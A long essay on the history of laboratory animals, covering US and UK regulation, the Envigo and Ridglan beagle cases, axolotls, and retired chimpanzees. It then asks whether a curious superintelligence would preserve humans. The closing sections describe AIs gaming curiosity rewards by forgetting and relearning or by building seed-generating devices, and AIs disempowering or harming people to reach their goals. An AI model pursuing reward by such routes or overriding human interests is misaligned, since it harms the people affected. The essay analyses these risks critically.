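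### Stolen dogs and the Silver Spring monkeys

Congress passed the original American law, the Laboratory Animal Welfare Act, in 1966, after two magazine stories. In November 1965 *Sports Illustrated* reported that Pepper, a family's Dalmatian, had disappeared from a farm in Pennsylvania and died in an experiment at a New York hospital. The following February *Life* published photographs of starving dogs at a dealer's property in Maryland. The law required animal dealers to have licences and set standards for the care of dogs, cats, primates, guinea pigs, hamsters and rabbits. It did not regulate what scientists did to the animals during an experiment.

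The next large change followed an undercover investigation in 1981, when Alex Pacheco, who had recently co-founded PETA, volunteered at a laboratory in Silver Spring, Maryland. The psychologist Edward Taub was cutting the sensory nerves in monkeys' arms there to find out whether they could learn to use the limbs again. Pacheco photographed dirty cages and monkeys with untreated wounds, and police seized 17 monkeys.

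A judge convicted Taub of six counts of failing to provide proper veterinary care. After a second trial only one count remained, and in 1983 Maryland's highest court overturned that too, ruling that the state's cruelty law did not apply to his federally funded research. Taub later developed a therapy, based partly on his monkey research, that helps some stroke patients regain the use of an arm. He could have kept the cages clean and dressed the monkeys' wounds while still studying the nerves, so the case against the laboratory did not depend on the research being useless.

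Campaigners also went to court to keep the monkeys from returning to the laboratory's control. In 1986 a federal appeals court ruled that the campaigners had no standing to sue.

*Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012) traces the committee system Congress created in 1985 to public concern after exposures of abuse at several federally funded laboratories. The 1985 amendments to the Animal Welfare Act also required exercise for dogs and conditions that promote the psychological well-being of primates. Researchers had to consider alternatives to painful procedures, but did not have to use them.

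### Do committees ever refuse?

Animal research committees rarely turn a proposal down. Azilagbetor and colleagues cite figures showing no rejections in several European countries, including Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Committees that review research on humans also approve nearly everything, but the people asked to take part can still refuse.

A high approval rate can have good causes. Researchers know the rules and may drop or rewrite a weak plan before anyone votes. Swedish committees approved most applications between 1989 and 2000, 18.1% of them only after changes, according to *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*. Most of the changes were refinements, so the committees made some experiments gentler without stopping them.

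The best-known test of committees' judgment is Plous and Herzog's *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research* (2001). They recruited a random sample of 50 American committees, each of which submitted three animal behaviour proposals it had recently reviewed. A second committee then reviewed each of the 150 proposals. The two committees' approval decisions were statistically unrelated.

This finding is weaker than it sounds because, according to Hansen and colleagues, the original committees had approved 98% of their own proposals. With only about three rejections out of 150, it would be hard to detect a link between the decisions even if there was one. The opinions on quality are more revealing. Reviewers found 61% of the proposals hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about the type and number of animals, and committees rated their own institution's proposals much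 more favourably than outsiders did.

A home committee can question the researcher and may know the laboratory, so better information could explain some of its leniency. The study is also 25 years old and covers only behavioural research. Even so, it is hard to explain how committees that seriously considered refusal could approve 98% of proposals, many of them unclear or badly designed.

Committee membership may be part of the reason. Hansen and colleagues obtained membership lists from 21 of the institutions that received the most NIH money. On average, 67% of members were animal researchers, and only 10% had no connection to the institution. Nearly all the chairs were also animal researchers. Two of the three authors worked for PETA, but the data came from the institutions' own filings with the government.

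In Sweden, laypeople and animal welfare representatives make up half of each committee. *Animal Research, Accountability, Openness and Public Engagement* reports that political parties and animal welfare groups choose the lay members. Yet Swedish committees also approved most applications. Adding outsiders may make experiments gentler, but it does not seem to lead to many refusals.

### Breaches and penalties in Britain

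In 2024 the British regulator audited 68 of the 134 establishments, ten of them without warning, and most audits took one day. That year it closed 146 cases in which someone had broken the Act or a licence condition, according to the Home Office. In nine of them, animals had not received enough food or water. Laboratories reported 69% of the cases themselves, and audits uncovered 3%.

The cases involved 22,204 animals, but 15,577 of them were mice and rats in one building where the temperature and humidity controls had failed. The regulator judged that the breaches caused more than brief, mild harm to 189 animals, including 99 fish and 58 mice. That year, researchers graded about 48,000 experimental procedures as severe. Nearly all the severe suffering that the authorities knew about in British laboratories was therefore legal.

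In three-quarters of the cases, the only penalty was advice from an inspector. The regulator also sent 36 letters of reprimand and issued two compliance notices, which set out what a licence holder must do to prevent another breach. In a parliamentary debate in February 2026, covered in Westminster Brief's *Animals in Science Regulation Unit*, one speaker said this could "hardly be described as a robust inspection system".

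The low share of breaches found by audits could mean that laboratories report most of what goes wrong, or that one-day visits, usually announced beforehand, miss most of what goes unreported. More unannounced visits would help distinguish these explanations.

The most serious offences can lead to a fine or prison. In 1997 a court convicted two workers at Huntingdon Life Sciences, a testing company, of cruelty to beagles under a law older and more general than the 1986 Act. An undercover television film had shown them mistreating the dogs. The case contradicts a claim by the campaign group Animal Aid that nobody has ever been prosecuted for harming a laboratory animal, though the claim may be true of the 1986 Act.

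### Envigo

Envigo, a large American supplier of laboratory animals, bred beagles in Cumberland County, Virginia. In 2021 PETA placed an undercover worker there. The Department of Agriculture cited the site for 74 violations of the Animal Welfare Act, including poor veterinary care and too little food, according to the Farmville Herald's *Envigo agrees to plea deal in Cumberland beagles case* (2024). The citations did not lead to the dogs' removal.

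In May 2022 federal authorities searched Envigo's site and found nearly 450 animals in acute distress, according to the Associated Press' *Company that bred beagles for research pleads guilty to neglect* (2024). The Justice Department sued, and Envigo gave up more than 4,000 beagles and closed the site. Announcing the plea agreement, Todd Kim, who led the department's environment division, said that staff had withheld food from nursing mothers and killed dogs without proper sedation. The company had also kept a vet who botched operations, because executives thought it would be too hard to find another, according to a prosecutor (WTVR, 2024).

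Envigo pleaded guilty in June 2024. Its sentence that October included a $22 million fine, at least three years of probation and an outside monitor, according to the Justice Department's *Animal Breeder Sentenced in Animal Welfare and Water Pollution Crimes*. Envigo's parent company, Inotiv, guaranteed more than $35 million in total payments. The plea agreement also barred both companies from breeding or selling dogs.

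Half of the fine was for the treatment of the dogs and half for polluting a local waterway with sewage. Conspiring to break the Animal Welfare Act was a misdemeanour (dvm360, *Dog-breeding research company to be sentenced for inhumane treatment of Beagles*, 2024), while the water offence was a felony (EPA, the federal environment agency, 2024). The Act's criminal penalties apply to dealers and exhibitors but not to research facilities, so a university that treated its dogs the same way would normally face civil penalties or the loss of grants.

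### Ridglan Farms

Ridglan Farms in Blue Mounds, Wisconsin, bred beagles for research for more than 60 years. It was the second-largest operation of its kind in the country, according to *What does the end of Ridglan Farm's beagle breeding operation mean* (Martin and Thomas, 2026). In 2024 campaigners asked a state court to act, and former employees testified that staff who were not vets had routinely operated on dogs' eyes without pain relief. In January 2025 a judge found probable cause to believe that the farm had committed animal cruelty. The farm denies mistreating its dogs.

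A special prosecutor agreed not to charge Ridglan Farms if it gave up its breeding licence by 1 July 2026, according to FOX6's *Ridglan Farms beagles* (2026). The settlement did not at first free the dogs or stop the farm's own research. On 18 April 2026 activists tried and failed to remove the dogs, and one said that officers had used tear gas.

Later that month two charities agreed to buy 1,500 of the dogs for an undisclosed sum. In June the farm agreed to close permanently and hand over another 475 (News/Talk 1130 WISN, *Wisconsin Beagle Facility to Close Permanently*, 2026). The last dogs left on 12 August, bringing the number released since 1 May to more than 2,100 (Polcyn, *Ridglan Farms beagles*, 2026). PETA credited years of public pressure. The threat of prosecution and the charities' money probably mattered too, since the farm sold the dogs only after agreeing to give up its licence.

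### Who sets the limits

Most of these limits came from people outside the laboratories. Magazine readers wrote to Congress about stolen dogs, an activist photographed the Silver Spring monkeys, and prosecutors and judges acted against the two breeders. Scientists contributed the three Rs, and British laboratories report most of their own breaches, though their licences require many of those reports.

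Getting the Ridglan beagles out took power over the people who kept them, as well as sympathy for the dogs. The activists who tried to take them cared as much as anyone did, but left without a dog. The beagles got out through the efforts of a prosecutor who could threaten charges and charities that could pay.

The public has also sympathized more with some species than with others. Envigo and Ridglan became national news because they bred dogs. No comparable campaign has brought mice under the American Animal Welfare Act.

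The animals had no part in any of these decisions. Courts did not hear them as parties, and sometimes turned away the people who tried to speak for them. In 2002, scientists who did not want the extra regulation could lobby Congress to write the exclusion of mice into the Act. The mice depended entirely on people to object for them, and too few members of Congress objected to stop the exclusion from passing.

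## Has being interesting to scientists ever saved animals?

The axolotl is the best example of a species that scientific interest has helped keep in existence. This Mexican salamander normally keeps its gills and lives in water all its life, and it can regrow a lost leg. Reiss, Olsson and Hossfeld (2015), in *The history of the oldest self-sustaining laboratory animal*, describe it as thriving in laboratories worldwide while critically endangered in its native habitat near Mexico City. Chimpanzees in American laboratories are another strong example, because the government stopped experimenting on them and still paid for their care.

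### How many wild axolotls are left?

Nearly all wild axolotls live in the canals of Xochimilco, a district of Mexico City. The first three estimates in the table come from AArk (2020), an assessment by a group that plans captive breeding for amphibians. The rest come from *Axolotls are on the brink. Can we bring them back?* (McCoy, 2025), an article for Conservation International, a charity that supported the latest survey.

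| Year | Axolotls per square kilometre |
|---|---|
| 1998 | 6,000 |
| 2004 | 1,000 |
| 2008 | 100 |
| 2014 | 36 |
| 2025 | No estimate; nets caught none at 115 sites |

These estimates are based on very few animals. In 2002 and 2003, researchers cast nets more than 1,800 times over 39,173 square metres of canal and caught 42 axolotls, or about 1,070 per square kilometre, which is close to the second estimate in the table. This calculation assumes the nets caught every axolotl in the water they covered, so the true number was probably higher. But missed animals are unlikely to explain a fall from 6,000 to 36.

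The 2014 density was one axolotl per 28,000 square metres, or about four football pitches. Luis Zambrano, the biologist who led the survey, guessed that fewer than 1,000 remained, and perhaps fewer than 500, according to Scientific American's *Biology's Beloved Amphibian--the Axolotl--Is Racing toward Extinction*. In 2025 his team found traces of axolotl DNA in the water, which shows that some survive but not how many.

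Collecting for laboratories is not among the main causes of the axolotl's decline. Carp and tilapia, which a UN food programme introduced in the 1970s and 1980s, eat the eggs and young, and storms wash sewage into the canals. El Financiero's *La lucha de científicos contra la extinción del ajolote en su hábitat* (2026) adds that people have closed some canals to make room for football pitches.

### What did the laboratories keep?

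Most laboratory axolotls descend from animals that a French expedition took from Xochimilco in the 1860s. Thirty-four reached Europe alive in 1864, and six went to the natural history museum in Paris, according to *What the salamander eye has been telling the vision scientist’s brain*. They bred so well that their offspring soon spread to other collections. In the 1930s some descendants went to the United States, where breeders occasionally added newly caught animals. The main American colony is now at the University of Kentucky.

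Tens of thousands of axolotls live in laboratories and home aquariums. In 2023, researchers in the EU and Norway used 16,031 amphibians from outside the two most common groups of laboratory frogs, and the European Commission lists the axolotl as one of the main species among them. That is many times Zambrano's guess for the entire wild population.

Laboratory axolotls differ slightly from wild ones, however. In 1962 somebody found an albino tiger salamander, a related species that lives on land as an adult, near Willmar, Minnesota. Rufus Humphrey, a biologist at Indiana University, wanted to breed its albino gene into axolotls. When his hybrid embryos began to die, he and his colleagues used microsurgery and transplanted cell nuclei to produce embryos that carried the gene. In *Identification of Mutant Genes and Introgressed Tiger Salamander DNA*, Woodcock, Vaughn-Wolfe and colleagues (2017)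 used the colony's breeding records to find that by 2000 every axolotl in it was descended from that tiger salamander.

Breeders usually remove unwanted DNA by crossing hybrids back to the original species for several generations. Each cross halves the average share of foreign DNA, from 50% in the first hybrids to 25%, then 12.5%, and ten in a row would leave about 0.05%. Among the hybrids' descendants, Woodcock and colleagues counted 4,884 matings that contributed to the present colony. Only 196 of them, or 4%, were crosses back to pure axolotls, and these were spread over three family lines. The pedigree suggests that an average axolotl in the colony has 5.8% tiger salamander DNA, about as much as after three crosses back in a row.

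Woodcock and colleagues also tested DNA directly, comparing 158 genetic markers in 12 axolotls. They chose animals that they expected from the pedigree to have the most DNA from an original axolotl founder. On average, each carried tiger salamander DNA at 12 of the markers, or 7.6%. They concluded that the laboratory animals are a distinct, hybrid strain.

The colony is also inbred. Scientific American puts the average axolotl's inbreeding coefficient at 35%, slightly less than two generations of brother-sister mating would produce. That is far below the level of an inbred mouse strain, but scientists worry that a new disease could spread through animals this genetically similar. The Kentucky colony has already had large unexplained die-offs. Arturo Vergara Iglesias, a biologist who breeds axolotls near Xochimilco, said that the Kentucky animals often have too many fingers.

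Laboratory axolotls are still axolotls in more than name. In the average animal tested, more than nine-tenths of the markers showed no tiger salamander DNA, and they still regrow their limbs. But laboratories chose which animals to breed for their own purposes, not to preserve the wild species. Wild axolotls can sometimes lose their gills and become land animals, while laboratory ones normally do so only if researchers give them hormones. A superintelligence could preserve humanity in much the same sense by breeding a few dozen people and altering their descendants to suit its research.

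### Can captive axolotls return to Xochimilco?

Some Mexican scientists keep axolotls to preserve the wild kind. In 2022 a research centre beside the canals had 300, descended from animals caught there in 2007, according to *Identification of enterobacteriaceae causing septicemia in the axolotl Ambystoma mexicanum*. The centre's director, José Antonio Ocampo, told El Financiero that it tries to keep the animals as close to the wild form as possible. He said the species as a whole is safe because of captive colonies, but is in danger in its natural habitat.

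Releasing captive axolotls has had mixed results. According to AArk, a 2012 attempt to restock the canals with nearly 10,000 axolotls failed. Scientific American reports that a few thousand were released in 2013, and that some survived and seemed to breed the next year. Ramos, Mena and colleagues put radio transmitters in 18 captive-bred axolotls and released them in two protected places, a restored canal in Xochimilco and a pond in an old quarry (*Movement ecology of captive-bred axolotls in restored and artificial wetlands*, 2025). All of them survived about six weeks of tracking, and the recaptured ones had gained weight. Birds ate two of the Xochimilco animals after the study ended.

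The experiment is encouraging because captive-bred axolotls could find food, but it was too small and short, with 18 animals over six weeks, to show that a population would last. It also took place in water that people had cleaned or that was already suitable. By August 2025, farmers and scientists had created 21 protected canal sites, with filters of wood, gravel and plants that keep out carp and tilapia. In May 2026, Ocampo's centre was waiting for permission to release about 800 more axolotls.

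In 2017 Zambrano estimated that saving Xochimilco would cost a million dollars a year for ten years, but he had been unable to raise money even for a new census. Laboratories had little practical reason to pay for the lake, since they could breed axolotls in tanks. Tatiana Sandoval Guzmán, who studies regeneration in Dresden, pointed out that wild animals might have genes or mechanisms that laboratory animals have lost. Even so, axolotls' usefulness in the laboratory had not brought in enough money to look after the wild ones.

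### How American laboratories acquired chimpanzees

In the 1950s the US Air Force began acquiring young chimpanzees from Africa for research on flight, and in 1961 NASA sent one of them, Ham, into space. Trappers often killed mothers to take their infants. According to Michigan Public (2022), the three oldest residents of Chimp Haven, the national chimpanzee sanctuary in Louisiana, were all 61 and were probably born in the wild.

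Medical researchers valued chimpanzees because they can catch human diseases that most other animals cannot. Experiments on them helped scientists develop a vaccine against hepatitis B and identify the hepatitis C virus. An international treaty on wildlife trade largely ended chimpanzee imports in the 1970s. In 1986 the NIH started a breeding programme, mainly to supply AIDS research, but HIV rarely made infected chimpanzees ill. Laboratories soon had more chimpanzees than they needed, and the NIH stopped breeding its own in 1995.

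Laboratory staff usually kill surplus mice. In 1997 a National Research Council committee advised against killing healthy chimpanzees to reduce their numbers. Three years later Congress passed the CHIMP Act, which created a federal sanctuary system for chimpanzees that researchers no longer needed.

### How the experiments ended

In 2010 the NIH planned to send almost 200 chimpanzees from a facility in Alamogordo, New Mexico, to a laboratory in Texas where scientists could experiment on them again. No one had done invasive research on them for about a decade. Campaigners and New Mexico politicians objected, and senators asked for an independent review. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, published the review in December 2011.

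The NIH had asked whether science needed chimpanzees. The committee decided that it could not answer without considering ethics, because the closeness of chimpanzees to humans calls for a stronger justification. It proposed that biomedical research on them should have to meet three conditions:

- The knowledge must be necessary to advance public health.
- No other animal or method could provide it, and researchers could not ethically get it from human volunteers.
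- The chimpanzees must live in social and physical conditions that suit their species.

The committee concluded that most current biomedical research on chimpanzees was unnecessary. It split evenly on whether chimpanzees were needed to develop a vaccine to prevent hepatitis C. In 2013 the NIH decided to retire about 310 of its roughly 360 chimpanzees and keep up to 50 for future research. In November 2015 it decided to retire those 50 too. Since the 2013 decision it had received only one application to use chimpanzees, which the applicants later withdrew.

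Captive chimpanzees in the United States also gained legal protection in 2015. The government had listed wild chimpanzees as endangered since 1990 but treated captive ones more leniently. Once it ended that distinction, a laboratory needed a permit for research that could harm a chimpanzee, and had to show that the work would benefit the species. The listing did not ban all research on chimpanzees, though Lincoln Park Zoo's *Zoo Partner Chimp Haven Receives Final Alamogordo Chimps* (2025) describes such research as having become illegal at this point. The listing did rule out the usual purpose of medical experiments, which was to help people.

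### The chimpanzees that stayed at Alamogordo

Some retired chimpanzees stayed in the laboratory. In October 2019 the NIH decided that some chimpanzees at Alamogordo were too frail to move. Campaigners sued, and in 2022 a federal court ruled that the NIH was breaking the CHIMP Act, according to Species Unite's *Victory! Alamogordo Chimps to be Moved to Sanctuary*. Kathleen Conlee of the Humane Society of the United States told Michigan Public that even an apparently healthy 16-year-old chimpanzee can die of a heart attack, so heart trouble was no reason to keep the animals there.

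The NIH changed its mind in November 2024, after learning that more than half of the caregivers at Alamogordo expected to retire within months (Michigan Public, 2024). Only 23 chimpanzees were left by then. Another 21, almost half of the chimpanzees there, had died since the 2019 decision, according to the campaign group in Species Unite's *Final 23 surviving Alamogordo chimpanzees to be moved to sanctuary*.

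One chimpanzee, Patricia, died during the move, probably because of the anaesthetic, according to WBHM's *Aging former research chimps move to Chimp Haven*. Staff then got the others into their crates without anaesthetic and had no further problems. The risk that worried the NIH was real, but it could be reduced. Many of the 21 that died at Alamogordo were old or ill and might have died soon anywhere, but they lost the chance to spend that time in larger groups in a forested sanctuary.

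Greenfieldboyce (2025) reported for NPR that by April 2025, almost all of the roughly 300 chimpanzees the NIH owned or supported had reached Chimp Haven. A small number stayed at two facilities in Texas, some because they had a close bond with a companion too frail to travel.

### Why were the chimpanzees spared?

The chimpanzee experiments probably stopped when they did mainly because scientists had little need for them. By 2011 researchers could do much of the work with cell cultures, genetically altered mice or human volunteers. Almost nobody asked to use the 50 chimpanzees that the NIH kept in reserve. But this does not explain why the chimpanzees are alive, because researchers also have no further need for most mice when a study ends, and staff kill them.

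Likeness to humans is a better explanation. It made chimpanzees useful in medicine, and later made it hard to defend experimenting on them or killing them. Researchers had always known about the physical likeness but still infected chimpanzees with hepatitis. Jane Goodall and others, who wanted to know how chimpanzees live, then watched them in the wild making tools, forming long friendships and mourning, which gave the public reasons to care about them. This is the best evidence for the hope that scientists' curiosity protects the animals they study.

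Public pressure turned that sympathy into decisions. Campaigners blocked the 2010 transfer, petitioned for the endangered listing and sued over Alamogordo. They did not always win quickly. The NIH agreed to move the last animals almost two years after the 2022 court ruling, and it gave staffing as its reason for the move.

A chimpanzee can live for more than 50 years, and the expense of feeding and housing one gave the NIH a reason to stop breeding them. But killing the existing chimpanzees would have been cheaper than retiring them, so cost cannot explain why they were sent to sanctuaries.

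Chimp Haven tries to prevent its chimpanzees from breeding, so its population will shrink as they die. Scientists use up individual laboratory axolotls, but the line continues because researchers need more animals. People who want both themselves and humanity to survive would need more than either species got from science.

### Great apes in British and EU law

In 1997 the British government announced that it would no longer license experiments on great apes (chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans). It called this a matter of morality and argued that such animals should not be treated as expendable. British laboratories had not used any since the current law took effect in 1986, so the decision ended no research.

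The EU directive of 2010 bans the use of great apes in research. Subject to the Commission's approval, a government may make an exception if the research is essential to preserve the species, or if a life-threatening or debilitating disease breaks out unexpectedly among people. The ban therefore rules out routine research on great apes but may not protect them when people most need them as research subjects.

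In 2023, EU and Norwegian laboratories used 4,392 non-human primates that had not been used before. The European Commission's table lists no great apes among them, and about 87% were long-tailed macaques. In 2022 the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the main list of threatened species, classed this monkey as endangered and named trapping for research among the threats. Research organisations dispute the assessment. If it is right, the monkey's usefulness to science is helping to reduce its wild population, even though laboratories also breed the species.

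### Killed because they were rare

Collectors' interest has also led people to kill some of the last members of a species. The great auk was a large, flightless seabird of the North Atlantic. Sailors killed most of the birds for meat, feathers and oil, but as the auk became scarce, museums and private collectors paid well for skins and eggs. In June 1844 a party of Icelanders landed on the rock of Eldey and killed the last confirmed breeding pair, whose egg produced no surviving chick, and sold the two birds to a dealer.

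The naturalists John Wolley and Alfred Newton went to Iceland in 1858 to look for living great auks, and found only people who remembered killing them. Biologists still know little about how the birds raised their young or lived at sea. Elon Musk argues that a curious AI would keep humans to avoid losing information. But the collectors who paid for great auks wanted skins and eggs, and so lost most of the information about how the birds lived.

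The northern elephant seal survived both hunters and scientific collectors. Hunters killed so many for their oil that by the 1880s naturalists thought the species might be extinct. In 1892 an expedition collecting for the Smithsonian Institution found eight or nine on Guadalupe Island, off Mexico, and killed seven. The collectors justified the killing by saying that the species seemed doomed and museums had few specimens.

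The species probably survived because elephant seals spend most of the year at sea, so the collectors could not have found them all. Charles Townsend, who had been on the 1892 expedition, returned in 1911 as director of the New York Aquarium and brought back six young seals alive. Mexico protected the species in 1922, and more than 200,000 northern elephant seals are alive today.

A reader made a similar objection to Musk in a letter to the Guardian in July 2023, soon after he said that a superintelligence would find humanity interesting. The collectors of 1844 and 1892 presumably found auks and elephant seals much more interesting than bare rock, and their interest made the remaining animals more likely to die.

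### When does interest protect an animal?

Whether scientific interest keeps a species going depends first on whether scientists need living animals. Laboratories keep breeding axolotls because researchers can watch a leg regrow only on a living animal. A museum can keep an auk's skin for centuries without needing any living auks. Scarcity can make the skins more valuable and give collectors a reason to take the remaining birds sooner.

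Even research that requires living animals gives individuals little protection, as with laboratory mice. The chimpanzees lived on after their usefulness ended because people also valued them for their likeness to humans. Elephant seals recovered once a government decided they should exist whether or not a museum wanted more. Musk compares future humans to the chimpanzees that people leave alone in the forest, but leaves out the decades of campaigning it took to get chimpanzees out of laboratories.

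Scientists sometimes supply the other reason themselves. Zambrano hated counting axolotls at first, but has since spent more than 20 years trying to save their canals. Goodall went to Africa to observe chimpanzees and became their best-known defender. Newton later campaigned for a British law to protect seabirds. These people came to care about the animals they studied, which is probably the best reason to hope that a curious keeper would be kind. But Harlow studied affection in monkeys for years and went on isolating them, so even humans don't always come to care, and an unaligned superintelligence might never do so.

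## Would a superintelligence need living humans in order to study them?

Laboratories keep axolotls alive because researchers need living ones, but museums that wanted great auks needed only their skins. So whether a superintelligence's curiosity would protect people depends partly on whether it could learn what it wanted without living humans. Schmidhuber has defined curiosity precisely enough to calculate when a curious AI would lose interest.

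### Curiosity as saved bits

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes a learner that stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to write it down. Storing every frame of a video of a falling apple takes a lot of space, but once the learner has worked out how things fall, it can predict most of each frame from the earlier ones and store only its prediction errors. Newton's law of gravity shortened the record of all falling objects in this way, and Einstein's theory shortened it further by explaining cases that Newton's law got wrong.

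The learner's reward for curiosity is the number of bits (binary digits) that it saves:

reward = C(old method, record) − C(new method, record)

Here C is the number of bits a method needs to store the record. The learner has to apply both methods to the same record, so it earns a reward only for finding a better method. Suppose the record takes 1,000 bits at first and the learner improves its method four times.

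| Improvement | Bits before | Bits after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| 2 | 600 | 450 | 150 |
| 3 | 450 | 420 | 30 |
| 4 | 420 | 415 | 5 |

The rewards add up to 585 bits, more than two-thirds of them from the first improvement. The total equals the starting length minus the final length, because each length in between is added once and subtracted once. However long the learner studies this record, its total reward from it can never exceed 1,000 bits.

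This limit holds only if the learner's losses are subtracted from its reward. In an experiment in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026), a learner's gains and losses added up to −0.072, so it finished slightly worse than it started. Counting only the gains gave a total reward of 1.417. If only gains counted in the example above, a learner that slipped back from 415 bits to 600 and then relearned what it had forgotten would earn another 185 bits each time. An AI rewarded this way would never run out of reward, but it could earn it by forgetting and relearning instead of by watching people.

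Schmidhuber's learner is interested only in things that it cannot yet predict but could learn to predict. It is bored by a dark room, which it can already predict perfectly, and by static on a screen, which it will never be able to predict.

Juergen Schmidhuber predicts that AIs would be interested in people only for a time. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said of life, "Once they understand it, they lose interest." He thinks this would give people some protection.

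Laboratory animals have rarely been safer after their keepers lost interest in them. When a study ends, staff kill most of the mice, partly to free the cages for another study. If AIs lost interest in people, people would be safer only if the AIs also wanted nothing that people need. Schmidhuber expects that they won't, because the rest of the solar system gets about two billion times as much solar energy as Earth does.

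### Could people stay interesting?

Musk hopes that an AI would want to see what humanity becomes. Schmidhuber's formula allows for this, because the record grows whenever the learner observes something new. The total reward is then:

total reward = starting length + bits that new observations add − final length

The added bits are those needed to store each observation by the method the learner is using when the observation arrives. Suppose an AI has compressed its record of humanity to 415 bits, and another year of watching people adds 200, making 615. If it then finds a pattern that shortens the whole record to 500 bits, its reward is 115. If the year's events were pure chance, the record stays at 615 and the reward is zero. If the AI could already predict the year almost perfectly, the observations might add only 5 bits, which leaves very little to save.

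People would therefore stay interesting to the AI for as long as they kept doing things that it could not yet predict but could learn to. Human life surely offers far more to learn than a falling apple does, but a superintelligence would also learn much faster than people do. Nobody knows how long it would take to run out of things to learn.

Each additional person would probably teach an AI less than the one before. In Schmidhuber's example, a learner that has seen many faces stores a typical one and records only how each new face differs from it. By the same reasoning, the first few thousand people would teach an AI a great deal about people in general, and later ones would mostly add details. Schmidhuber's learner also drops a subject when something else offers more progress for the same effort, so an AI like it would keep studying people only while nothing else it could study or build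 offered more.

### The fruit fly objection

In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), published soon after Musk presented the plan, Scott Alexander pointed out that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". He argued that an AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness. If it found both interesting, it might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also keep people in tanks and poke them to see what happened.

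Alexander thinks that an AI that did choose to study human flourishing would eventually learn what it wanted to know and move on. After a thousand years it might prefer to study intelligent lizard-people. It might also be interested in something about us other than our flourishing. He suggests that if fingerprints turned out to be the most complex and unpredictable thing about humans, the AI might grow a trillion fingers in vats.

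These scenarios are deliberately absurd, and Alexander doesn't claim to know which is likely. But researchers already do less extreme versions of some of them. For example, they use mice with motor neurone disease that get a dummy treatment as a control group, and Calhoun had his smaller colony killed so he could examine the females' wombs.

Alexander also doubts that anyone could give an AI the right kind of curiosity. Developers train AIs partly by rewarding some behaviours and discouraging others, but different goals can lead to the same behaviour during training. An AI that explores jungles and distant moons may want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it might empty the solar system, since an empty one is easy to know completely. An AI that was curious only about things that already exist might stop people from having children, because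 children would make the world more complicated.

In another of his examples, an AI measures interest by complexity, so it replaces humans with random noise, which is more complex. Schmidhuber's definition avoids this problem because noise offers no progress. But Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity can be satisfied extremely well by something people would find very boring, and Schmidhuber's does seem to have this weakness.

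### A better supply of surprises

*Taking the AI's Perspective*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the weakness. An AI that wants to find simple explanations for its observations could build devices that produce complicated data from a simple starting number, called a seed, and then reveal the seed. Yudkowsky raised this with Schmidhuber in 2009, after Schmidhuber's conference talk on his theory.

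Suppose a device turns a 128-bit seed into a billion bits that look random. Until the AI learns the seed, it has to store all billion bits. Afterwards it needs only the seed and a short program, so it saves almost a billion bits. One version of Schmidhuber's measure also counts computing time, adding one bit to the stored length each time the computing time doubles. Even a billion steps would add only about 30 bits.

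People would struggle to compete with this. Schmidhuber estimates that a brain can store a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits a second, or about 300 trillion bits over 95 years. A device producing a billion bits a second would generate that many in three and a half days, and the AI could save nearly all of them. It could also build as many devices as it liked. In *Formal Theory of Fun and Creativity* (2010), Schmidhuber's ideal agent invents things that it "does not yet know but can easily learn", and what the devices provide fits that description fairly well.

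A defender of Schmidhuber could reply that the devices teach the AI nothing important, since each seed explains only one string of digits. Designers could reward the AI only for predicting a fixed set of observations that it cannot influence. The 2026 experiments give this idea some support. When the researchers scored learners on the data the learners were taking in, they measured progress of 29 to 30, but only 0.72 to 0.74 on a sealed set of test data in two of the three conditions. An AI scored on a sealed set would gain little from the devices. But a fixed set offers limited reward, like the 1,000-bit record, so the AI would lose interest in people once it could predict the set well.

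*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, generalizes the argument with the example of an AI that loves symmetry. Human bodies are fairly symmetrical, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is no reason to expect the AI to protect people, because it could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if it insisted on humans, it could clone the most symmetrical one, and it could fit more people into farms than into houses and cities.

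Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to egg farming. Farmers still need hens to make eggs, but they have bred hens that lay faster and keep them in very unpleasant conditions because that is the cheapest way to get eggs. The pressure to treat hens better comes from people who care about hens. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that, whatever an AI's goal, it could almost always find a more efficient way to reach it than letting people live free and happy lives. They accept that an AI might treat people well if it cared about them at least a little.

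The record of laboratory animals fits this argument well. Researchers bred mice to be almost identical, kept them in small cages, and began replacing some of them once cell tests could serve the same purpose. However, the argument is strongest for an AI that pursues one goal as far as it can. An AI with many goals might be satisfied with less than the maximum of each, and could then let people live even if their atoms would be more useful for something else.

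Yudkowsky and Soares also cite an experiment on beetles to show that a process can reach a target in ways its observers would never choose. Biologists once wondered why foxes don't evolve to eat fewer rabbits and so avoid famine. In the late 1970s, Michael Wade and his colleagues bred beetles under conditions that favoured groups with small populations. None of the beetles held back from eating. Instead, some became worse at laying eggs, some took longer to grow up, and some developed a taste for eating larvae. The comparison is loose because a superintelligence, unlike evolution, would probably understand what people value, though it could do so without sharing those values.

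### Investigating without curiosity

An AI could also investigate the world without being curious. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would most likely do so by calculating the value of information, which is how much learning a fact is expected to improve a decision.

For example, suppose an AI wants to build on land where people live. Building openly gains it 100 units if they accept this and nothing if they resist, and it thinks both equally likely. A more cautious plan gains 70 either way. Without further study, the AI should choose the cautious plan, because building openly gains only 50 on average. If it could first find out how people would react, it would gain 100 half of the time and 70 the other half, or 85 on average. The information is therefore worth 15 units, and the AI should study the people if doing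 so uses up less than that. Once it has the answer, it has no reason to study the same question again.

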